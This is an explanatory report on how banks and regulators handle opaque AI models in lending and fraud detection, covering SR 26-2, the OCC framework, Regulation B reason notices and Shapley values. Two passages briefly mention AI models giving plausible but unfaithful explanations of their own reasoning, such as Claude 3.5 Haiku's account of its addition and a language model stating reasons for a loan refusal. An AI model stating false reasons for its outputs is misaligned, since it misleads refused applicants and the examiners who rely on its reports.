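The Treasury's central finding was that there "seems to be a lack" of a suitable comprehensive framework for testing and auditing black-box AI. Such a framework would guide a firm through assessing the inputs, the outputs, the training and the underlying model. For example, a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications would need to know how to check the documents that go in and the summaries that come out, assess the vendor's training data and procedure, and examine the model itself.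 The Treasury wanted the framework to be repeatable and to suit firms of different sizes and complexity.

The finding is cautiously worded and rests on limited evidence. The U.S. Treasury wrote that its observations reflected participants' perceptions and were not an authoritative assessment of how firms used AI. It also left out consumer protection and disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The report therefore does not examine loan refusals, where a missing explanation may matter most to the person affected. In December 2024 the Treasury published a second report, which covered AI in financial services more broadly.

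The finding and the advice were not rules, and the interviewees were not asking for new ones. Every participant said that existing financial regulation left room for prudent innovation, and some worried that different regulators would impose conflicting requirements. They lacked a method, though many had drawn on NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, and the Treasury promised to help develop a version for finance. It also thought that banks' existing practices for managing model risk might help with problems such as bias and false outputs, but that it was not yet clear whether more guidance was needed.

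Six resources for the financial sector followed in February and March 2026. One was the AI Lexicon, which provides the common vocabulary that interviewees had asked for in 2023. The others included a paper on explainability in finance and a framework with 230 control objectives, which are results that a firm's safeguards should achieve. The objectives give firms a definite list to work through, but a firm with a black-box model still needs a test that can show whether it has achieved them.

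### The model risk guidance of April 2026

Bank supervisors were giving advice on models long before generative AI. From April 2011, their main document was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. It dealt with model risk, which arises when a bank bases decisions on a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, had also recognised that opacity could undermine this approach. In May 2022, OCC official Kevin Greenfield told a congressional task force that explainability was one of four key risks of AI. According to the summary of his testimony in Mayer Brown's *Supervisory Expectations For Artificial Intelligence Outlined By US OCC* (2022), a bank that cannot explain an AI process may be unable to apply model risk management to it, and may harm customers or break consumer protection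 rules without realising it.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a new letter, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, so it would not cover a line of code that refuses everyone with an income below $30,000. It would probably cover a scorecard based on logistic regression or a neural network that estimates the probability of repayment.

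A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions such as starting a payment), which firms had described to the Treasury as particularly hard to explain. The agencies call these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management and governance practices. The guidance covers the neural network that scores an application but not a language model that reads the applicant's letter and recommends a refusal.

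For the models it does cover, the Federal Reserve describes three components of validation. The first is conceptual soundness, for which reviewers examine the model's design, including the choice of data and the assumptions. They can ask whether owning a home should earn 25 more points than renting on a scorecard, but a neural network gives them no such number to discuss. The agencies acknowledge that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical" for others.

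A bank could benchmark its network by running the old scorecard on the same applicants. If the two models' results differed far more often for young renters than for anyone else, reviewers would know to examine those cases, but not whether the network had learned a real pattern or a bias. Matching results could also mean that both models had the same fault. Interpretability measures might give more direct evidence, but the agencies do not specify which measures to use or how to check them.

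The second component is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. It works well on opaque models because it does not depend on how the model reached its output. A lender can take the borrowers the network gave an 80% chance of repaying and check whether about 80% of them did. However, the lender cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The third component, ongoing monitoring, checks whether a model is getting worse as customers, products or markets change.

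The agencies also keep the principle of "effective challenge", under which experts who are independent enough to be objective examine a model critically and have the standing to get it changed. Internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and does not repeat the validation. An auditor might therefore confirm that the bank followed its procedure for validating a network without finding out how the network makes decisions.

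A separate chapter covers vendors' models. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for a model it built itself, but says the same principles apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance. The agencies do not require vendors to supply this information, so a bank has to obtain it through its contract or rely on monitoring and outcomes analysis.

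Banks are under little direct pressure to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies say that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden. SR 11-7 was also issued as guidance, but according to a commentary in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

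The American Bankers Association welcomed the change because it made room for responsible innovation. The commentator in American Banker agreed that guidance written for conventional statistical models had been a poor fit for language models and that the uncertainty had slowed banks down, but saw a risk in removing a framework without replacing it, since examiners would still ask banks how they controlled these systems. In May 2026, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, interpreted an OCC report on risks to banks as a sign that guidance on AI governance was coming.

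### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners, who inspect banks, evaluate how banks use AI. The title, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), uses a term that an executive order introduced across the federal government that autumn. The OCC applies the term to the technologies previously called artificial intelligence and to their promise and potential, so it includes ordinary customer-service chatbots. The OCC states that it prepared the document with the help of such a system and that a human reviewed and approved it.

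The framework is mainly about generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance had left out. It has sixteen components, including testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit. The OCC lists credit decisions among the normal business activities the framework covers. In late 2023, firms had told the Treasury that they were not using generative AI where explanations were needed. About three years later, examiners have a framework that discusses its use in lending.

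#### Explaining and tracing outputs

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse increase, with less weight given to how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By this reasoning, a bank does not need to treat a model as high-risk just because its workings are opaque. A language model that is low-risk when drafting memos could be high-risk when used to refuse loans.

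Explainability is one factor in rating a particular use of AI, along with others such as the decision's reversibility, the system's autonomy and the sensitivity of its data. *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk*, published by Legal 500 (2026), describes explainability as whether an output can be traced to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations. The OCC's example is the adverse action notice, in which a lender gives a rejected applicant the reasons. The OCC places real-time credit decisions in the top tier of four, called critical. It places AI-assisted underwriting, in which the system helps to assess an application, in the second.

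This ties the amount of explanation to a specific need, which is more useful to a bank than a general demand for explainability. But a reason can look sufficient in a notice without being what caused the decision. A language model asked to justify a refusal could cite the applicant's debts in an explanation as convincing, and as unfaithful, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. An examiner would need further evidence to tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

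The rating also depends on judgement. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or assign fixed controls to each tier. Two banks could therefore weigh the same weakness in explainability very differently.

The OCC says that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC also warns that the complexity and opacity of these systems may make it harder to work out how a requirement applies, explain an outcome or detect a violation. A bank therefore has the same duty to an applicant it refuses even if it cannot explain the refusal.

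#### Testing systems that keep changing

Banks traditionally validate a model before they first use it and periodically afterwards. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC considers validation at a single point in time potentially insufficient for generative and agentic AI. These systems can produce different outputs from the same input, and their behaviour can change when someone edits the prompt or a vendor updates the model. If a bank tests a chatbot in March, the results may no longer hold in June.

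Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, one correct answer is weak evidence that it is reliable. Suppose each answer about a late fee has an independent 1-in-200 chance of being wrong. A single test will miss the fault 99.5% of the time. Asking the question 500 times gives the bank about a 92% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, but it tests only one wording of one question.

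*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the OCC encourages testing that allows for such variation. The OCC also encourages testing for made-up facts, inputs designed to mislead the system, and different behaviour in response to similar prompts. How thorough, frequent and independent the tests should be depends on the stakes of the use. Morrison Foerster add that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A chatbot that is right 99.5% of the time performs well on average, but at 100,000 answers a month it would still mislead customers 500 times.

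Some of the suggested safeguards do not require anyone to understand or predict the model. The National Law Review article lists restricted permissions, limits on how fast a system can act, and circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. For example, a $500 transfer limit prevents an agent from transferring $50,000, whatever happens inside the model. Such limits are much less useful when the decision itself causes the harm, as when a system wrongly refuses a loan.

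#### Records, reviewers and vendors

The OCC suggests banks document what a system is for before they deploy it. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), this can include what the system is not designed to do, which data it may access and when a person must review its work. Banks may write these boundaries "in terms that can be tested". An inventory may link each use to its owner, provider, permissions and monitoring.

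Such records let an auditor check a system's behavior without examining its computation. If the purpose statement says that a chatbot may answer questions about accounts but may not waive fees, the auditor can search its logs for waived fees. The OCC also suggests that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank's data governance may extend to prompts, outputs and logs, which would help with such a search. But a log that contains an application and a refusal doesn't establish why the application was refused.

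Human review can compensate for some of this if it is more than a formality. The National Law Review article reports that the OCC expects a useful reviewer to have the expertise, information and authority to reject or change an output. Opacity makes it difficult to give reviewers the information they need. A loan officer who sees only the model's recommendation and justification has little basis for disagreeing with it, but can make an independent assessment if given the original file too.

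Banks that buy their AI also face the problem that the vendor can change it. The framework's questions include whether the vendor must give advance notice of material changes and whether the bank has sufficient rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate the system. According to the National Law Review article, a vendor may add AI to a product the bank already uses without the bank realizing how the risk has changed. A bank has to negotiate protections like these in its contract, and a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get them from a large AI company.

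#### An aid for examiners

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that the text mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The firm also calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to issue a framework specifically about AI.

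Banks have good reason to read the framework, because their examiners may consult it. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to pay close attention to it when they develop compliance programmes, and Legal 500's article suggests that banks that use AI in lending keep records that can explain why a loan was refused. The framework's influence will depend on how examiners use it, and the OCC expects to update it regularly.

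Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework does mention adverse action notices, but it treats the ability to give reasons as one consideration in an optional risk rating. It does not give applicants who get no clear reason any protection beyond existing law.

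### How much of the 2024 gap remains

The Treasury wanted a framework to help firms assess four parts of a black-box system. The April guidance and the OCC framework address all four to some extent, for different kinds of models.

| What to assess | April guidance: conventional models | OCC framework: mainly generative and agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Quality and relevance of data | Quality and origin of data, including prompts |
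| Outputs | Comparison with real outcomes, monitoring | Tests for false, varying and manipulated outputs, monitoring |
| Training | Review of data selection and modelling choices | Origin of the data and the model, information from vendors |
| The model itself | Review of the design, interpretability measures or benchmarking | Explainability as a factor in the risk rating |

The most progress has been in testing outputs. Banks now have official suggestions, which the 2024 report did not provide, for testing systems whose answers vary and whose vendors keep updating them. Training is harder to assess because most banks did not train the language models they use. They can ask vendors where the data came from, but vendors may not know or may not be willing to say.

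Guidance can do least about the opacity of the model itself. Even Anthropic's researchers, who had full access to their company's models, could trace only part of the computation. A supervisor cannot turn such research into a routine procedure for a bank that can only query a vendor's system. A supervisor can reasonably ask the bank to consider the lack of explanation when deciding where to use the model, which is roughly what the OCC does. This approach is more systematic than the Treasury's advice to use such systems only when explainability is unnecessary, but it still gives the bank no way to explain an output.

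The Treasury also wanted the framework to be repeatable. A bank can repeat a test of its chatbot and compare the results, but two examiners might reach different conclusions about whether a rationale is sufficient or which tier a use belongs in, because the OCC leaves both to judgement. A fixed formula would make the ratings more consistent, though it might fit badly as the technology changes.

The guidance covers only part of the financial sector. The April letter is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but in the Treasury's interviews it was the smaller firms that depended entirely on vendors. OCC examiners may apply the November framework to community banks if they tailor it to each bank's size and risks, Newsroom America reports. The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations. State-chartered banks and insurers have other supervisors, even if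 they buy the same chatbot from the same vendor.

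## Deciding how much explanation a use needs

The Treasury advises using unexplained systems only where explainability is unnecessary, but leaves banks to work out which uses those are. In *Navigating the Neural Network*, Hammer (2024) proposed sorting financial uses of AI by their potential impact and risks, so that regulators could tailor explainability requirements to each. A bank can sort its own uses in the same way. Before choosing a kind of model, it can identify the decision and the people affected by its errors, then ask whether it can reverse the decision, and then list who needs an explanation and what they would do with it.

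The procedure gives different results for a language model that searches internal documents for staff, a model that holds suspicious payments, and a model that refuses loans.

### Who bears the errors

A tool's description can leave out the decision that depends on it. If a bank employee uses "document search" to find last year's slides, an error wastes a few minutes of her time. But if she looks up the rule on refunding late fees and gets an outdated one, she may refuse a refund that the bank owes a customer.

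A fraud-detection model can hold a genuine payment or let a fraudulent one through. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model holds 900 of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the genuine ones. The model is right about 99.5% of all payments, but about 85% of the payments it holds (4,995 of 5,895) are genuine. Those holds inconvenience customers who have done nothing wrong, and the 100 frauds the model misses cost the bank or its customers money.

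A loan model can approve someone who will default or refuse someone who would have repaid. The lender sees the defaults but not which refused applicants would have repaid, so it knows much more about the errors that hurt it than about those that hurt applicants.

### Whether the bank can undo them

A bank can reverse an error only if somebody notices it. An employee can check a search result in seconds if the tool shows her the document it came from. A customer whose payment is late will usually complain, and the bank can then release the money, although even a day's delay could make someone lose a house purchase. Money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Holding a payment is therefore usually easier to undo than sending it, so a bank can justify holding payments on fairly weak evidence as long as someone reviews them quickly.

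A lender can reverse a loan refusal, but the applicant needs an explanation to know whether she has grounds to ask. If the lender recorded her income as $24,000 instead of $42,000, she can have the error corrected only if she learns that income was the reason for the refusal.

### Who would use an explanation

*Managing explanations*, the paper from the Bank for International Settlements series, observes that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences. The explanation needed varies considerably with the person and the use.

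| Who | Searching documents | Holding a payment | Refusing a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Usually needs no explanation | Wants to know how to get the payment released | Wants reasons, to correct an error or improve a later application |
| Validator | Checks that answers match the documents | Checks which patterns lead to holds and whether they still indicate fraud | Checks that each input variable has a defensible effect |
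| Examiner | Checks that staff see only what they are allowed to see | Checks that holds do not fall unfairly on some customers | Checks that the stated reasons are lawful and real |
| Engineer | Finds out why the tool missed a document | Finds out why false alarms have increased | Finds out whether an error came from the data or the model |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, distinguishes global explanations from local ones in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A global explanation describes how a lending model behaves across all borrowers, and a local one describes what produced a single output. A validator mostly needs a global explanation. A refused applicant needs a local one, because she could know that income is usually the most important variable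 and still not know whether a mistyped debt caused her refusal.

More detail can also do harm. If a bank tells customers that it holds payments above $2,000 to new recipients, fraudsters will send $1,999. The bank should tell customers only how to confirm that a payment is genuine.

Even a correct explanation is useless to someone who cannot follow it. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty finance professionals. One had shown business colleagues a chart of how much each variable contributed to a credit model's scores. The colleagues did not understand it because they were used to regression coefficients, so the interviewee had to translate the chart by hand into descriptions of how each variable affected the score. Customers may have even more trouble. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the UK's Financial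 Conduct Authority found in October 2026 that some firms had assumed their AI outputs were clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood them.

### The argument for readable models

Once a bank knows who needs which explanation, it can choose among a model simple enough to read, a complex model with post-hoc explanations, and an unexplained model limited by other controls. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models. *Managing explanations* cites her paper for the warning that widely used post-hoc methods can misrepresent the models they are supposed to explain.

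A simple model used to explain a complex one may give the wrong reasons for a decision. Suppose a lender explains a neural network's refusals with a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. If the tree and the network agreed on everyone, the lender could use the tree and drop the network. If they agree on only 95% of 2,000 refused applicants, the tree would have approved the other 100, so it cannot explain why the network refused them. Even when both refuse the same person, they may do so for different reasons. A scorecard avoids this problem because the calculation that produces its decision is also the explanation.

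The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, but how much less depends heavily on the data. Credit data are mostly tables with a row for each applicant and a column for each variable. Variables such as income and debt are already meaningful, so a simple model can make good use of them. A photograph, by contrast, consists of millions of pixels, each of which means little by itself.

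Evidence from finance suggests that the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model varies. Evite and colleagues report that institutions generally find their most accurate models the least transparent, but they also cite a 2023 study by Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas in which some readable models performed very well at a relatively low "cost of explainability". *Managing explanations* accepts that complex models often predict better, but notes that Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute doubt that they always do. It also mentions a 2025 proposal to constrain a credit model's internal logic during training to improve both its predictions and its readability.

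A lender can measure the difference in accuracy on its own data. It trains a scorecard and a network on the same past loans, then uses each to pick the 10,000 safest of 12,000 later borrowers. Suppose 400 of the scorecard's picks defaulted, compared with 380 of the network's. At a loss of $5,000 per default, the network would have saved $100,000. It would also have given loans to 20 more people who repaid, so applicants benefit from accuracy too. However, a difference this small could be due to chance, so the lender should repeat the comparison on other loans before giving up the scorecard, which it can read.

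A fair comparison between a black-box model and a readable one requires giving both the same data. Evite and colleagues interviewed someone who described a bank whose credit card base grew by 40% after it introduced a black-box credit model. The model used unusual variables, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app and used cash machines. Much of the growth may have come from those variables, and if so, a readable model that used them might have achieved a good part of it.

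For language tasks, readable models are hardly an option. A scorecard that gives points for words would score "the bank refunded the customer" and "the customer refunded the bank" the same, because they contain the same words. A model has to handle word order, context and the many ways of saying the same thing, and no one has written a short table that does this well. The sparse networks described earlier have readable circuits, but only for simple tasks and in models far less capable than the ones banks buy. Keyword search is readable, but an employee who types "late fee" will not find a policy that refers only to "overdue charges".

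### Whether proven reliability is enough

In the same year as Rudin's paper, the philosopher Alex John London argued that in medicine proven reliability can be enough without an explanation. Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain, such as aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A patient would be sensible to choose a treatment that demonstrably works over one that has a better theory but worse results. By the same reasoning, customers are better off with an opaque fraud model that stops 900 of 1,000 frauds than with a readable one that stops 700 at the same rate of false alarms.

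Defenders of this view can add that human reasoning is opaque too. A loan officer cannot observe what in her brain led her to refuse an applicant, and the reasons she gives may be a rationalisation, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. It would be inconsistent to demand a complete account from a model but not from her.

The comparison is fair, but banks make their loan officers follow a lending policy, record their reasons and submit to review. A colleague can question an officer about a case and compare her answers with the file. An officer's prejudice also affects only her own cases, whereas a fault in a model can affect every applicant at every branch. People need checks because their reasoning is opaque, so that opacity does not justify fewer checks on models.

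More seriously, tests establish reliability only for conditions like those tested. The Financial Stability Board warns that models trained on historical data may underperform in new market conditions. For example, a credit model trained when interest rates were low might learn that people with large variable-rate debts repay reliably. It would do well on test data from the same years but badly once rates rose. If the model were a scorecard, a reviewer could see that large variable-rate debts earned points and ask whether those borrowers would still repay if rates rose.

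Lenders also have weaker evidence of reliability than doctors do. In a drug trial, researchers observe both the patients who get the treatment and those who do not, but a lender does not see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could find out for some of them by lending to a random sample, but this would lead to extra defaults. When a bank holds payments, it can get the missing evidence by investigating them.

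Finally, a lender may owe an applicant reasons no matter how reliable its model is. Even if 95% of the model's refusals are correct, an applicant who is refused can't tell whether hers is among the other 5%. The law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to contest automated decisions, which is hard to exercise without knowing what to dispute. The analogy with medicine is weakest here, because doctor and patient both want the patient to recover, while a lender's interests can conflict with an applicant's.

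Proven reliability is therefore a good argument for an opaque fraud model and a poor one for an opaque model that refuses loans.

### How two international bodies handle the trade-off

*Managing explanations* starts from a position close to Rudin's, that supervisors could in principle require readable models, or at least sufficiently informative post-hoc explanations, where AI makes decisions in critical activities. The paper lists several weaknesses of post-hoc methods. For example, a small change in the data can produce a drastically different explanation, and there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. The paper concludes that a bank may need several methods. A bank could also have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones in a variety of scenarios.

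The paper would let supervisors grant a waiver to a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard but performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, it would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. The paper supports waivers on the grounds that banning such models could keep banks from managing risks and serving customers better.

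A supervisor would find it much easier to judge a model's performance than its explainability. Loan default rates can show that a model performs significantly better, but without an accepted measure of explanations, it is hard to say how far its explanations fall short.

The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. It suggests, as one compromise, a stricter output floor, which restricts how far a bank's own model can lower the requirement. This limits the damage from a wrong model without anyone having to understand the model. If the standard formula requires $100 million and the floor is 80%, a bank whose model calculates $60 million must still hold $80 million.

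The Financial Stability Board gives similar advice but bases the level of explainability on the use. It says that less explainable AI may be warranted in certain kinds of fraud detection because it predicts better, whereas AI that a firm relies on heavily for credit decisions may need to be more explainable. Firms should use post-hoc methods alongside other tools and avoid relying on any single method. Where explainability remains limited, they can compensate with tighter restrictions on use, more testing, comparison with other models and closer human review. If these controls do not reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, it should consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, "even if performance is inferior".

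A waiver under *Managing explanations* would require a supervisor to agree that the complex model was clearly better. The Financial Stability Board's practices are voluntary and leave that judgement to the firm, based on its own appetite for risk.

The FSB published the final version of its report on October 15, 2026. The changes reported in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* concern agents, such as a recommendation that firms set clear triggers for when an agent must get human approval. The final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), still warns that less explainable models can undermine transparency.

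### What finance professionals put first

The interviews by Evite and colleagues suggest that practitioners do not simply trade accuracy for explanation. Between April and November 2025, the researchers asked the twenty participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system had to meet before they considered the rest. Ease of understanding then determined whether people would use the system. Cost and speed limited what was practical, and one participant noted that finding the change that would have reversed a big model's decision can be very expensive.

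Compliance often included explanation. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial firm would not get approval without explainability. Two participants said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models in decision-making. Practice may be less uniform than they described. *Managing explanations* notes that some authorities accept, at least implicitly, that firms may use AI models to calculate regulatory capital.

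Participants also meant different things by accuracy. For a credit model, they meant few errors and stable performance. For a tool that answers questions from internal documents, one participant meant that the answer came from the source. A bank can check this without knowing anything about how the model computed the answer.

The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its sample is small and mostly European. The researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion and did not analyse them statistically. They interviewed only professionals, so the results do not show how applicants would rank an explanation against a slightly better chance of approval.

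### A choice for each use

The bank can reasonably use an unexplained language model for document search, within limits. Staff do not need to know how the model found a passage as long as they can read the passage. The tool should link each answer to its source and search only documents that the employee is allowed to see. If staff start settling customers' claims from its answers without opening the source, that is a new use, and the bank should go through the questions again.

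For detecting suspicious payments, a complex model with post-hoc explanations is a sensible choice. An analyst can use the explanation to decide where to start looking, such as at a new recipient or an unusual time of day. If the explanation is wrong, she loses a few minutes, because she investigates the payment itself. A time limit on holds would protect customers from a slow review.

An opaque system can also write readable rules. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them, which the fraud team must approve. The agent contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% from the same period a year earlier, though the case study does not separate its effect from that of the bank's other measures. This design lets people examine a rule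 before it stops anyone's payment, even if they cannot follow how the agent arrived at it.

For loans, the bank should start with a readable model, such as a scorecard, and anyone who wants to replace it should have to show a substantial gain. A neural network can serve as a benchmark for the scorecard. Where the two disagree, a loan officer can review the file again, and analysts can look for a variable the scorecard lacks. *Managing explanations* reports that international insurance supervisors have suggested a similar restriction for insurers, who would use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

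A language model can also extract figures from an applicant's documents and leave the decision to the scorecard. One bank in the Financial Stability Board's report used generative AI this way for small-business loans, as well as for drafting and risk detection, and cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The extracted data was only somewhat more than 80% accurate, so staff would have to check the figures. They can compare an income figure with a payslip, which is much easier than judging whether a model was right to recommend a refusal.

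A bank may still find that a network predicts repayment so much better that it wants to use the network for refusals, and the OCC's risk tiers do not rule this out. The bank then depends on post-hoc explanations for refusals, where a false explanation does the most harm, and has to establish what actually lowered each applicant's score.

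## Explaining a single decision

A U.S. lender that refuses someone credit must explain why, so it needs to know what lowered the applicant's score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the explanation whether the lender uses a scorecard or a neural network.

### The duty to give reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of the regulation. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, which deals with refusals, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them.

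The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, and it must disclose the real one, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is also not enough, according to the rule quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a bankers' forum discussion.

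The rule requires accurate reasons but little detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. If a lender records an applicant's income as $24,000 instead of $42,000 and gives "income" as the reason, she will not learn of the error from the notice, but she will know what to ask about.

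Even with a scorecard, the lender has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. The CFPB accepts two methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors where she falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing minimum, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

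The 31-year-old renter from the scorecard example had 90 points and needed more than 100. The lowest total that passes on that scorecard is 105. With made-up averages, the two methods give these results:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 41 | 6 | 36 | 1 |
| Income | 40 | 34 | none (6 above) | 50 | 10 |
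| Home | 15 | 30 | 15 | 23 | 8 |

By the first method, the main reason she was refused is that she rents, and income is not a reason at all, while by the second the main reason is her income. Both answers are accurate, since either owning a home or earning more than $50,000 would have got her the loan. Each factor's contribution is easy to calculate in a readable model, but the result depends on a baseline that someone has to choose.

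### Which guidance on complex models still stands

The CFPB issued two circulars that applied this duty to AI. Circular 2022-03 barred lenders from using complex algorithms if that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). Under Circular 2023-03, lenders could not simply use the CFPB's sample forms, which list common reasons for a refusal, if those reasons did not reflect the actual one, according to a summary by ICBA, a trade association of community banks (*CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI*, 2023).

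The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025). The agency now wants to issue guidance only where that guidance is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. It is also cutting its enforcement back to what the law requires, so it sees no pressing need for guidance. And it does not think anyone's reliance on the documents is enough reason to keep them. The notice describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but the CFPB will not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

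The circulars only interpreted the duty to give accurate reasons, so the law, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require them. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July 21. The National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, confirms that the amendments did not change the notice requirements. The amendments mainly ended liability under the regulation for disparate impact, and a pending lawsuit seeks to overturn them. A discrimination claim under the amended rule requires proof of intent, a standard that is hard to apply when a neural network has learned a stand-in for ethnicity that nobody chose.

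The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a document on complex models published that January, is not on the list of withdrawals. It describes examinations of auto lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that lenders had not validated the accuracy of their method for choosing reasons, and told them to do so. The lenders then updated their procedures and reported on their validation work.

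The CFPB wrote in the same document that lenders may use post-hoc explanations but must be able to validate their accuracy. That statement is weaker now because it relied on the 2022 circular. The official interpretation still supports much the same conclusion, because a lender that has never checked its explanation method has little basis for claiming its reasons are accurate.

The CFPB may also have issued a newer circular. Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, and that the circular holds lenders fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons when they use complex algorithms. Liput runs a company that sells risk management services to lenders. His description closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two. A lender should check with the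 CFPB before relying on the newer circular.

### Shapley values

Nobody can look up how many points each variable contributed to a neural network's decision. The most common substitute is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In a credit model, the input variables are the members, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's result and the average.

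Suppose a network gives each applicant an approval chance between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.70. One applicant has high debt and a short credit history, and her result is 0.20. Someone who knew only about her debt would expect 0.50, and someone who knew only about her credit history would expect 0.60.

Debt lowers the expected result by 0.20 if it is the first fact to become known, but by 0.40 if the short history is known already. The Shapley value is the mean over all possible orders:

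| Order | Change due to debt | Change due to history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| History first | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 |
| Mean | −0.30 | −0.20 |

Together, the two values account for the full 0.50 drop from the average. A notice based on them would list debt first and credit history second.

With more variables, the general formula for variable i is

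φᵢ = sum over all groups S that leave out i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

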